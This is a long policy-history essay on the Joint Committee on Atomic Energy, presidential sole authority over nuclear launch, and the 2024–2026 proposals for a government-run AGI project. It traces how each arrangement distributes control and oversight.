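Neither house debated the clause creating the JCAE at length. Section 15 gave it nine members from each house, and no more than five of each nine could belong to one party. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and every bill mainly about atomic energy had to go to it. It could summon witnesses and documents, hire the experts it thought necessary, and use the staff and facilities of government departments. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, whose 1961 study of the committee the Congressional Research Service draws on heavily, suggested that the committee may have been modeled on the wartime arrangement in which a few congressional leaders approved hidden funds.

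The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first organised itself on 2 August 1946, though according to its records it was not fully working until 1947. It was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the AEC to expand its programmes. Several features then made it far stronger than an ordinary committee.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. Most committees send a bill to one house, the other house writes its own version, and members of both negotiate the differences in a conference. The JCAE sent the same bill to both houses, and if they disagreed, its own members negotiated. From 1958 to 1977, only four annual Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) bills needed a conference. The JCAE had about 20 staff, when the law limited most standing committees to four professionals and six clerks. Its senators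 held the confirmation hearings for AEC commissioners.

Later laws added to the committee's powers. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain proposed actions to the committee and wait before carrying them out. The first such rule imposed a 30-day wait before the AEC could share restricted data with another country. These waiting periods gave Congress time to block a decision before it took effect, known as a legislative veto. The 1954 Act also required the Defense Department to inform the committee about its atomic work, and required Congress to authorise new AEC construction. By 1963 Congress had to authorise everything the AEC did.

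Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953 and also advised President Eisenhower, withheld some information from the committee, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led a bitter campaign against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. His successor, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the AEC. He later sided with the committee against Eisenhower's budget policy.

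### Whether the committee was a check

Green and Rosenthal called the JCAE "probably the most powerful congressional committee in the history of the nation". The Congressional Research Service quotes the scholar H. L. Nieburg, who reported that the committee got the credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, for saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals and for most of the civilian power programme. In each case the committee wanted more nuclear technology than some part of the executive did. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy if Congress had relied on ordinary committees.

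The committee did limit the president's freedom. It overrode budget ceilings, forced officials to share information while decisions were still pending, and from 1957 used legislation to start projects that the executive opposed. But its members shared a belief in nuclear power and seldom asked whether a programme should exist. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that nobody was clear about which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. When Senator Stuart Symington joined in 1971, he was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon, and by how much influence it gave Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme.

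Secrecy added to the committee's power over the rest of Congress. Symington had served for 18 years on the Senate Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He joined the JCAE to find out. Members of Congress outside the committee could not easily challenge its recommendations, and they usually received one agreed bill instead of competing proposals. The committee and the executive often settled important questions in private. Making the AEC answer to 18 well-informed legislators was a great improvement on the Manhattan Project, but hardly anyone could hold those legislators to account.

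The JCAE was therefore good at getting information but poor at restraint. This was partly because of its membership, since a committee with fewer enthusiasts might have used the same powers to slow the programme down. Secrecy made the problem harder to correct, because potential critics elsewhere in Congress lacked the facts.

### The end of the monopoly and of the committee

The original Act left little room for private nuclear power, which conflicted with Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under AEC licences, while the government kept its monopoly on weapons. The Act also set procedures for construction permits, hearings and judicial review. Companies still hesitated because an accident could ruin them, so Congress capped their liability in 1957.

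The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two conflicting jobs, promoting nuclear power and making sure that reactors were safe. As more commercial plants opened, critics argued that no agency could do both properly. In 1974 President Ford signed a law splitting the AEC. From 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production.

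The JCAE faced the same criticism. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Some of its members had begun to doubt its commitment to nuclear power, and because it was divided, it could no longer dominate the executive. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's chair, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's approval. The next year the House gave another committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy. In January 1977 House Democrats who wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to public health, waste and the spread of weapons stripped the JCAE of its powers. Congress abolished it that August.

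The JCAE's powers would be hard to recreate. The Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, and when the 9/11 Commission suggested a joint intelligence committee on the JCAE's model in 2004, neither house adopted the idea. The intelligence committees already had the same right as the JCAE to be "fully and currently informed", yet the commission judged congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional. The wording of the law evidently explains only part of the JCAE's success. The committee also depended on an executive that seldom fought back and on colleagues in Congress who knew little about the subject and were content to defer. A similar committee for AI would lack one or both of these advantages.

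### "Born secret" in court

The Restricted Data category outlasted both the AEC and the JCAE. Its best-known test came in 1979, when the political magazine The Progressive planned to print an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that the article still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

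*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge's opinion in the case, records that on 9 March he temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article. On 26 March he issued an injunction to last until a full trial. He reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, while a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation" (quoted by the Free Speech Center). As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. His order, reproduced in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, covered any information in the article that the secretary of energy designated as Restricted Data, so a member of the president's cabinet would decide what the magazine could not print.

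Judge Warren did not rely on the label alone. He found that the government had met both the standard in the Atomic Energy Act and a constitutional test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which required grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The case never reached the Supreme Court. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive printed the article in November 1979. Although the government had won its injunction, no appeal court had upheld the idea that information can be secret from birth when a private citizen works it out from public sources. The law had also failed in practice, because the injunction could not stop others from repeating Morland's work. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cite the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but expect such a scheme to face the same constitutional test.

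### Production without use

*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry Wellerstein began for the online archive The President and the Bomb, disputes the often-cited view that the Act is the legal basis for the president's power to order a nuclear attack. Section 6 lets the president decide which weapons the armed forces receive. This gives the president power over custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons, but does not settle who may order their use. The clause on the liaison committee comes closest to that subject, since it requires the commission to consult the committee's officers on matters that include the use of bombs. The Act sets no procedure for deciding on an attack.

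Custody gave civilians a practical check for a time. Under Truman the AEC held almost the entire stockpile, because officials feared that the military might use the weapons prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the armed forces took custody of nearly all of it. They still needed the president's permission to use the weapons, given directly or delegated in advance, but they no longer needed a civilian agency to hand the weapons over. Congress had no vote on these transfers, because section 6 had left them to the president, and the 1954 Act left that arrangement substantially unchanged. The JCAE could find out how many weapons existed and where they were, and it could push the AEC to build more. Neither Act required the president to consult the committee, or anyone else, before using nuclear weapons.

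## The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons

No statute sets out the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. Truman first asserted it in August 1945, after the Army had dropped two atomic bombs under an order he had not signed, and his advisers wrote it down as policy three years later. Both times, the aim was to keep the bomb from generals who might use it too readily. The argument that only one person could decide fast enough came later, with long-range missiles.

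### The bombing order and the halt, July–August 1945

On 22 July 1945 Marshall told his deputy, Thomas Handy, to prepare a directive for General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Groves wrote it, Stimson approved it without changes, and Handy sent it on 25 July. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. More bombs would follow "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The order, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, was issued with the approval of the secretary of war and the chief of staff. It mentions the president only in a paragraph on publicity, which allows only him and Stimson to release information. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Groves's later description of Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

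Because the order also covered later bombs, the Air Force needed no further permission to attack Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day Groves told Marshall in a memo that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which gave Truman a reason to wait. He also had a moral reason. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, cites the diary of Henry Wallace, then secretary of commerce, who recorded Truman saying that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Marshall's note covered only that bomb, but for the next three years the government had no clearer rule on who could order an atomic attack.

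### The custody dispute and NSC-30

*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes how the military pressed the Atomic Energy Commission throughout the tense spring of 1948 to hand over the bombs. On 21 July, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal brought a formal request to the White House. He argued that divided control could cause confusion or a failure to act in a surprise attack, and that forces had to handle a weapon regularly to use it well. He added that the military could spread the bombs among bases for prompt delivery, and that its experience with them would improve later designs.

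David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that this was a question of civilian control that only the president could settle. Truman told the group that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. This was a practical worry, since the bombs had no locks and anyone who held one could set it off.

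In 1948, the need for speed was an argument for giving the generals control of nuclear weapons, but Truman rejected it. This carried little risk because the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, and American forces were slow anyway. The head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, said in 1948 that a single bomber might need up to five days to take off.

In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, now secretary of the Army, asked the National Security Council who would give the order to use atomic weapons in a future war. He suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might give it, or that the government might reserve the decision for the president or some other official. The council responded with NSC-30, a top-secret paper adopted on 16 September 1948. It left the decision to use atomic weapons to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". Wellerstein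 identifies it as the first official document to establish the president's sole authority.

The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* gave the president the power to decide on using nuclear weapons but settled little else. It advised against deciding in advance whether or when to use the bomb. The council feared that any sign of hesitation would encourage Soviet aggression, and that open deliberation would confront Americans with a moral question too early. Congress and the public therefore had no part in the decision to give the president this power, and the council did not require him to consult anyone before using it.

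Truman soon defended this freedom against allies as well as generals. In December 1950, during the Korean War, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, sought a written promise of consultation before any atomic attack. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. In a 1951 paper, the State Department asserted that the president held the power "by statute", although the 1946 Act dealt with making and transferring weapons. President Kennedy was more candid in 1962, when he told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to be the president's, and that "History had given him this power".

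### How the decision came to take minutes

Soviet bombers, and then missiles, made speed an argument for the president's sole authority. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command planned on taking 40 to 45 days to go to war, and by 1957 it had cut this to two hours. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour. American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so an attacker can aim at them. A president who wants to use them before they are destroyed has to order the launch while the enemy's warheads are still in the air.

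The United States could still retaliate if the president waited, because its submarines at sea would survive. Dumbacher notes that a president may "ride out" an attack before responding, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces did not depend on launching early. The deadline of a few minutes comes partly from the speed of incoming missiles and partly from a decision to keep vulnerable missiles ready to fire. But riding out an attack would mean accepting nuclear explosions on American soil and losing most of the silos, and the president might not survive to give the order.

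### Predelegation and the locks

The need to respond quickly at first led the president to delegate some of his authority over nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States had little early warning and no reliable way to send a nuclear order quickly. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked what a commander should do when his radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him. That April he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president or had no time to.

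Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself because he worried about giving commanders too much freedom. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that an officer who faced a major Soviet move and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust" by himself. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Until 1968, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, no matter which country had attacked. Johnson removed much of this automatic response after all the advisers at an October 1968 meeting recommended changes. The last formal predelegation, for air defence with low-yield weapons, appears to have ended in 1992.

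Presidents could take the power back because engineers had built the means to exercise it centrally. Satellites and radars gave earlier warning, and better communications carried orders to the forces. From the 1960s the government also fitted weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from using the weapons. These locks gave presidents a physical barrier to replace the civilian custody that Truman had defended and Eisenhower had largely given up. Submarines were the last to get coded controls. Until the Pentagon finished installing them in 1997, crews retained some technical ability to launch their missiles without contact with the national command. For about half a century, then, presidents had less control in practice than official policy gave them.

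### How a launch would work

The Federation of American Scientists describes the current launch procedure, drawing partly on interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff planner. Long before a crisis, the president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve, the Pentagon turns it into targets and strike plans, and military lawyers review them. A military aide accompanies the president with the resulting menu of options, the "black book", in a briefcase called the "football".

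If a country fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat from their engines almost at once. Warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska would judge whether the attack was real and alert the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Officials would then join an emergency conference in rising order of seniority, unless the attack looked so large that the duty officer brought in the president immediately. Ground radars could confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch, but a president under pressure might act before that.

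The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. The president could consult other advisers, ignore them, or do nothing until the missiles landed. To order a strike, the president would read out a code from a plastic card known as the biscuit. The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. Within about a minute, the command centre could send the forces an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes.

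Launch crews would check the message against codes kept in their safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, so the other three could refuse without stopping the strike. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, and land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews received the order. Submarines could fire in about 15 minutes.

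The same procedure would apply if a president called the command centre without any warning of attack, but there would be no deadline. Kehler says he would have asked what was happening and why the president was bringing up nuclear weapons at all. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but only the senior officers at the command centre and Strategic Command would know enough to judge whether an order was legal, because a crew in an underground bunker cannot tell why it came. Weaver is not very worried about a president who starts a nuclear war out of nowhere. He sees much less protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

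Senior officials have twice tried to add safeguards of their own. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Neither man had clear authority to stop a lawful order, and the officers would not have had to obey either of them.

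### The case for sole authority

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2019) argues that it should not. Her main reason is deterrence. A nuclear force must work whenever the president orders it to, and only then. If enemies and allies thought that Congress might delay an order, they might doubt that the United States would respond. Some allies that rely on American protection could then decide to build their own weapons. She also argues that discussion in Congress could leak.

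Supporters also value a clear chain of command. If two people had to agree, an attack might kill one of them or cut off communications, or the two might disagree. The Federation of American Scientists gives weight to this objection and reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement while nuclear weapons exist. Truman's original reason, keeping the decision out of the military's hands, also still applies, and the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* counts this as a virtue of the procedure.

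The office has often made presidents cautious, which offers some reassurance. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines each president's experience of nuclear command. Most were horrified by the existing war plans, and although many made nuclear threats, they tried to avoid using the weapons. They consulted advisers but did not always follow the advice. The next president may not be as cautious, and a single exception could be catastrophic.

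Whitlark's deterrence argument is strong for retaliation but weaker for a first strike, when the president may have days to consult. She doubts that any president could win authorisation from today's divided Congress "even with an infinite timeline". She sees this as a reason not to ask Congress, because enemies would exploit the deadlock. Someone who thinks a nuclear war should need broad consent could see the same prediction as a reason to ask.

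### The case against it

The most widely understood objection to sole authority is that presidents are fallible. In a 2025 Atlantic article, excerpted as Bunk's *The President's Weapon*, Tom Nichols points out that nearly every president has had moments of instability or impaired judgement. Eisenhower had a heart attack, Kennedy secretly took powerful drugs for Addison's disease, and Reagan and Biden struggled with old age in office. Even a healthy president could fail under the time pressure. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason then. The United States has had several false warnings of nuclear attack, most of them during the Cold War.

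The constitutional objection concerns first use, because Congress has the power to declare war and a nuclear first strike would start a war or transform one already under way. Defenders of sole authority reply that presidents have often used conventional force without a declaration of war and that the commander in chief chooses the weapons once a war has begun. The courts have largely avoided the dispute.

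Other countries' practice suggests that nuclear weapons do not require sole launch authority. According to War on the Rocks, almost all nuclear states claim to have a version of a two-person rule, and many give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the military staff. The details are often secret, so these rules may be weaker than they sound. Still, several governments evidently think they can deter an attack while formally involving a second person.

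### Proposals for reform

Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to bar presidents from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war. The latest version of this idea is H.R. 669, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in January 2025, with a companion bill from Senator Ed Markey. The House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would bar federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or certain allies.

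That wording leaves it unclear whether there "has been" a strike when missiles are on their way but have not landed, so the bill might also prevent a launch on warning. Some supporters would welcome that, but it would bring back the deterrence objection that a ban on first strikes otherwise mostly avoids. Critics also say the bill would unconstitutionally restrict a commander in chief during a war. A 2019 version had 82 co-sponsors in the House and did not become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the current bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

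*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman 2017) proposes a check inside the executive branch. Before a first strike, the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. The proposal is meant to prevent both a president from ordering a strike without enough thought and officers from refusing a justified order because they doubt it. Officers would have a firm legal reason to refuse an order that lacked a certification, and more confidence in obeying one that was properly certified. The requirement would also make it harder for a hacker to insert a false order.

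The plan avoids asking Congress to settle when a president may decide alone to use nuclear weapons. Its weakness is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. Critics also object that it would give unelected officials a veto over an elected president. Both criticisms have some force, but a president who had to replace an attorney general before launching a first strike would at least lose time and alert other people. Whitlark would rather have these officials consult Congress in peacetime than take part in a launch. *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2025) describes a simpler bill that would require the defense secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal.

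Other plans would require the consent of the vice president and the Speaker of the House, or would require the president to consult advisers but not to follow their advice. Former defense secretary William Perry and the analyst Tom Collina want to relax the deadline by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off, and that rivals would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis.

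Congress has not acted on public unease about sole authority. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, published in August 2023, 61 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with it, though they may not agree on what should replace it.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 made the question urgent again. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) warned that the war had increased the risk of nuclear use by the president. In June both houses voted to direct the president to end the hostilities, which *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reported was a first since the War Powers Act of 1973. The war continued, and in September the House voted to limit it for a third time (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran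 for 3rd time*). By November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). Congress can vote against a conventional war while it continues, but a nuclear strike could be over before members reached the chamber, so any check on it has to operate before the launch.

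## Proposals for a national AGI project, 2024–2026

A national AGI project would give the US executive branch a direct role in building the most powerful AI, as customer, supervisor or owner. Most people who have proposed one since 2024 cite the Manhattan Project but borrow different parts of it. They agree most about urgency and government funding and least about who would own the models, and few explain who would give the orders.

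### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays on superintelligence. He presents it mainly as a prediction and compares it to the response to Covid-19, which many officials dismissed until a few weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects a similar turn in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery that China has infiltrated the American labs.

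Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would be in charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. As of December 2026, the leading labs are still separate private companies, but it is too early to call the forecast wrong because the period he named has barely begun.

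He departs from the 1940s on ownership. He imagines a joint venture between the AI labs, the big cloud companies and the government, perhaps set up through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He does not expect outright nationalisation, though he allows that it might happen. In a footnote he concedes that a joint venture would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

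The project would come much closer to the Manhattan Project in its secrecy. Researchers would work in a SCIF, a facility for handling classified information, and would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone might make a government project necessary, because he doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them.

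He wants Congress to have a larger role than it had during the war. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and he notes in another footnote that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. "We probably shouldn't repeat that here", he writes, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. That would help, but it would not give senators control over what those officials do afterwards. The Senate also confirmed the AEC's commissioners, and this gave it no vote on how presidents used the bomb.

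Aschenbrenner favors government command because he thinks that, without a national project, the head of a company could end up with enough power to overthrow the government. He would rather trust institutions that have lasted for centuries, including the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders. This is a persuasive reason to prefer elected government to a company's chief executive. But he also treats the nuclear chain of command as proof that those institutions work, and they have the least effect on a nuclear launch, because no court or legislator takes part and few officers could tell whether an order was illegal.

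In his forecast, he makes a strong case for moving control into the government but offers almost no design for dividing it there. He does not say whether the president, a cabinet secretary or some new body would decide how to use a superintelligence. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked on the question, and he calls the project's competence and chain of command more important than nearly everything else in AI policy.

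The same gap affects his plan for allies. He proposes a close alliance of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would pool talent and supply chains. He expects the allies to check how the United States uses superintelligence. Britain did obtain a veto over the bomb at Quebec, but Roosevelt granted this foreign check in secret, at the expense of a domestic one. He would make a looser offer to other countries, sharing peaceful benefits with them if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

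### The China commission's recommendation

Five months later, in November 2024, the idea gained official support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security and to advise it on what to do. All 12 members approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners ranked it among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations.

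Their definition of the goal is unclear, whereas Groves's engineers knew they had to build a bomb that exploded. They describe AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also say these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that equals a competent professional meets the first description, while the second is close to superintelligence. A government needs to know which it is funding, since the two could be years apart and carry very different risks.

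The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with money to pay for them. Agencies usually depend on annual appropriations, so longer contracts would reassure companies planning expensive data centres. They would also make it harder for Congress to change its mind, because cancelling a contract costs money. In 1942 Bush's committee similarly wanted to commit the government before Congress had voted the funds, though it did so in secret.

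The secretary of defense would also give a "DX rating" to items needed for AI. This is the highest grade in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which ranks military orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated or commercial ones. An electrical transformer manufacturer, for example, might have to supply the project's data centre before a city's power utility. Groves obtained the same kind of priority within days of taking over the Manhattan Project.

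Together these measures would give the executive branch a great deal of discretion. In their recommendation, the commissioners did not name a head for the programme, set a budget or settle who would own the resulting models. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and said, "We sort of left that to the executive branch". If Congress followed this advice literally, it would supply the money and the legal powers, and the president's officials would choose the companies and write the contract terms.

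Kuiken argued for urgency as a precaution, telling his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Secrecy makes this attitude understandable, but it means that no evidence could ever show that the race was unnecessary. The Manhattan Project likewise outlasted the fear of a German bomb that had driven it. The introduction to the commission's 2024 report lists AI beside semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries that China wants to dominate, an industrial ambition that falls well short of a crash programme for AGI.

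When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said there were definitely risks, but he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. It is easy to share their preference for an American AGI and still object to giving one American official control of it, because the preference concerns only which country should have the technology.

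The commission has since emphasised other policies. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) does not list an AGI programme among its ten key recommendations, although one of the ten, on technology competition with China, is in a classified annex. The public list includes a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030 and a plan to let China rent access to advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. The commission still wanted a short chain of command, but for trade restrictions. Another key recommendation is a single agency for export controls and sanctions, which would report directly to the president or one cabinet official so that it would not have to negotiate with other departments.

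USCC, now with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises its 30 recommendations. Those on AI cover independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and proof from chip exporters that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that Americans need. These measures would regulate what companies buy and sell, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made the government the industry's most important customer.

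The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, also recommended "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project in its memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). Short-term and long-term strategy teams would support them. Several programmes under different managers would concentrate less authority than the single organisation that Groves ran.

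### Testing the claim that the original was contracts with industry

Kuiken defended the commission's plan by telling Axios that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the space race "were all contracts with industry". If he is right, a national AGI project would be a familiar kind of government contracting, and critics who imagine the military taking over the labs have misread the history.

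He is right that companies did most of the physical work, and that a government can use contracts to move quickly without hiring an industry's whole workforce.

But the wartime contractors could not take the technology with them when they left, because the government owned it. An AI company that signed a contract today would already have its own models and research secrets and, in many cases, millions of paying customers. It could refuse a new contract and keep selling to everyone else. The commission's two powers, multiyear contracts and priority ratings, would not change this, because neither transfers a model to the government.

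Apollo fits Kuiken's argument better. NASA, a civilian agency, relied heavily on private contractors, and Congress debated its budget in public. But unlike AI companies, which have many buyers, NASA's suppliers had effectively only one customer for a Moon rocket, so they had little reason to keep the design and look for others.

A president who only buys AI has less control than one who owns it, because the companies can bargain or walk away. But officials can use contracts to pressure the companies without the open debate that a law on ownership would require. Congress argued over the Atomic Energy Act for almost a year, whereas it would have no comparable occasion to argue over the terms of a contract that an agency negotiated with OpenAI or Google under authority Congress had already granted.

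### Gladstone AI's plan

The most detailed proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that specialises in AI and national security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year studying how a government-backed project could work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers, special forces veterans and constitutional lawyers. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out many passages in the public version, so readers have to take some of the report's most alarming claims on trust.

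Harris and Harris mainly argue that America has no real lead over China while its labs remain insecure. They say Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of the leading labs. They think China will probably wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal what it needs, sabotage the company and finish the work itself. Their evidence includes public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and the opinions of unnamed security specialists. The public cases show that theft happens, but not that every lab is compromised or that China could finish the work quickly.

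In November 2024, former special forces operators toured a large AI data centre as part of the research for the paper. One described an attack costing about $20,000 that would destroy a critical component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months at the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The paper also identifies risks in the supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server even when it is switched off. Anyone who secretly altered these chips would have a way into the machines that train AI models.

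Harris and Harris conclude from this that the project would need a new data centre, since the preliminary finding of several teams studying the question was that an existing one could not be upgraded to the necessary standard. They would build it in a remote part of the middle of the country and staff it with vetted contractors. The models would run on a completely isolated network, with most communication hardware disabled. They also want American manufacturers to make as many of the components as possible, which they admit would take years.

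They do not think the government could hide the project itself. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officials to hardware engineers, agreed that its electricity use would reveal it. Splitting the computers among several sites would not solve the problem, because spies could attack the links between them. Designs, model weights and security methods would be kept secret, as they were in wartime, but Congress and the public would at least know that the project existed, which would be a considerable improvement on the hidden budgets of the 1940s.

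Personnel security would be harder than it was for Groves in one respect. The paper reports that a large share of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and that Chinese intelligence exploits family ties to China. Yet the Manhattan Project also depended on foreign-born scientists, and excluding all of them to keep out Klaus Fuchs would have deprived it of some of its best physicists. A project that dismissed much of its research staff because of their nationality might be safer from spies but slower than the companies it was meant to replace.

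Besides protecting American work, the plan aims to delay China's progress by covert and other means, which is the first of its three strategies. It insists that offensive operations belong in the project from the first day. It accepts that this could lead to escalation but argues that any serious attempt at superintelligence would provoke retaliation anyway. That may be true, but including offensive operations would change the project's place in government. Sabotage of a foreign programme is work for the intelligence agencies and the military, which act under presidential orders and mostly in secret. Combining it with AI research would extend their habits of secrecy to the research.

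#### Ownership and money

Harris and Harris asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies which part of government should own the project. They concluded that if a single department had to oversee it, the best choice would probably be the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience with infrastructure, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency, the CIA and others would support it. Most of the specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run such a fast-moving programme day to day.

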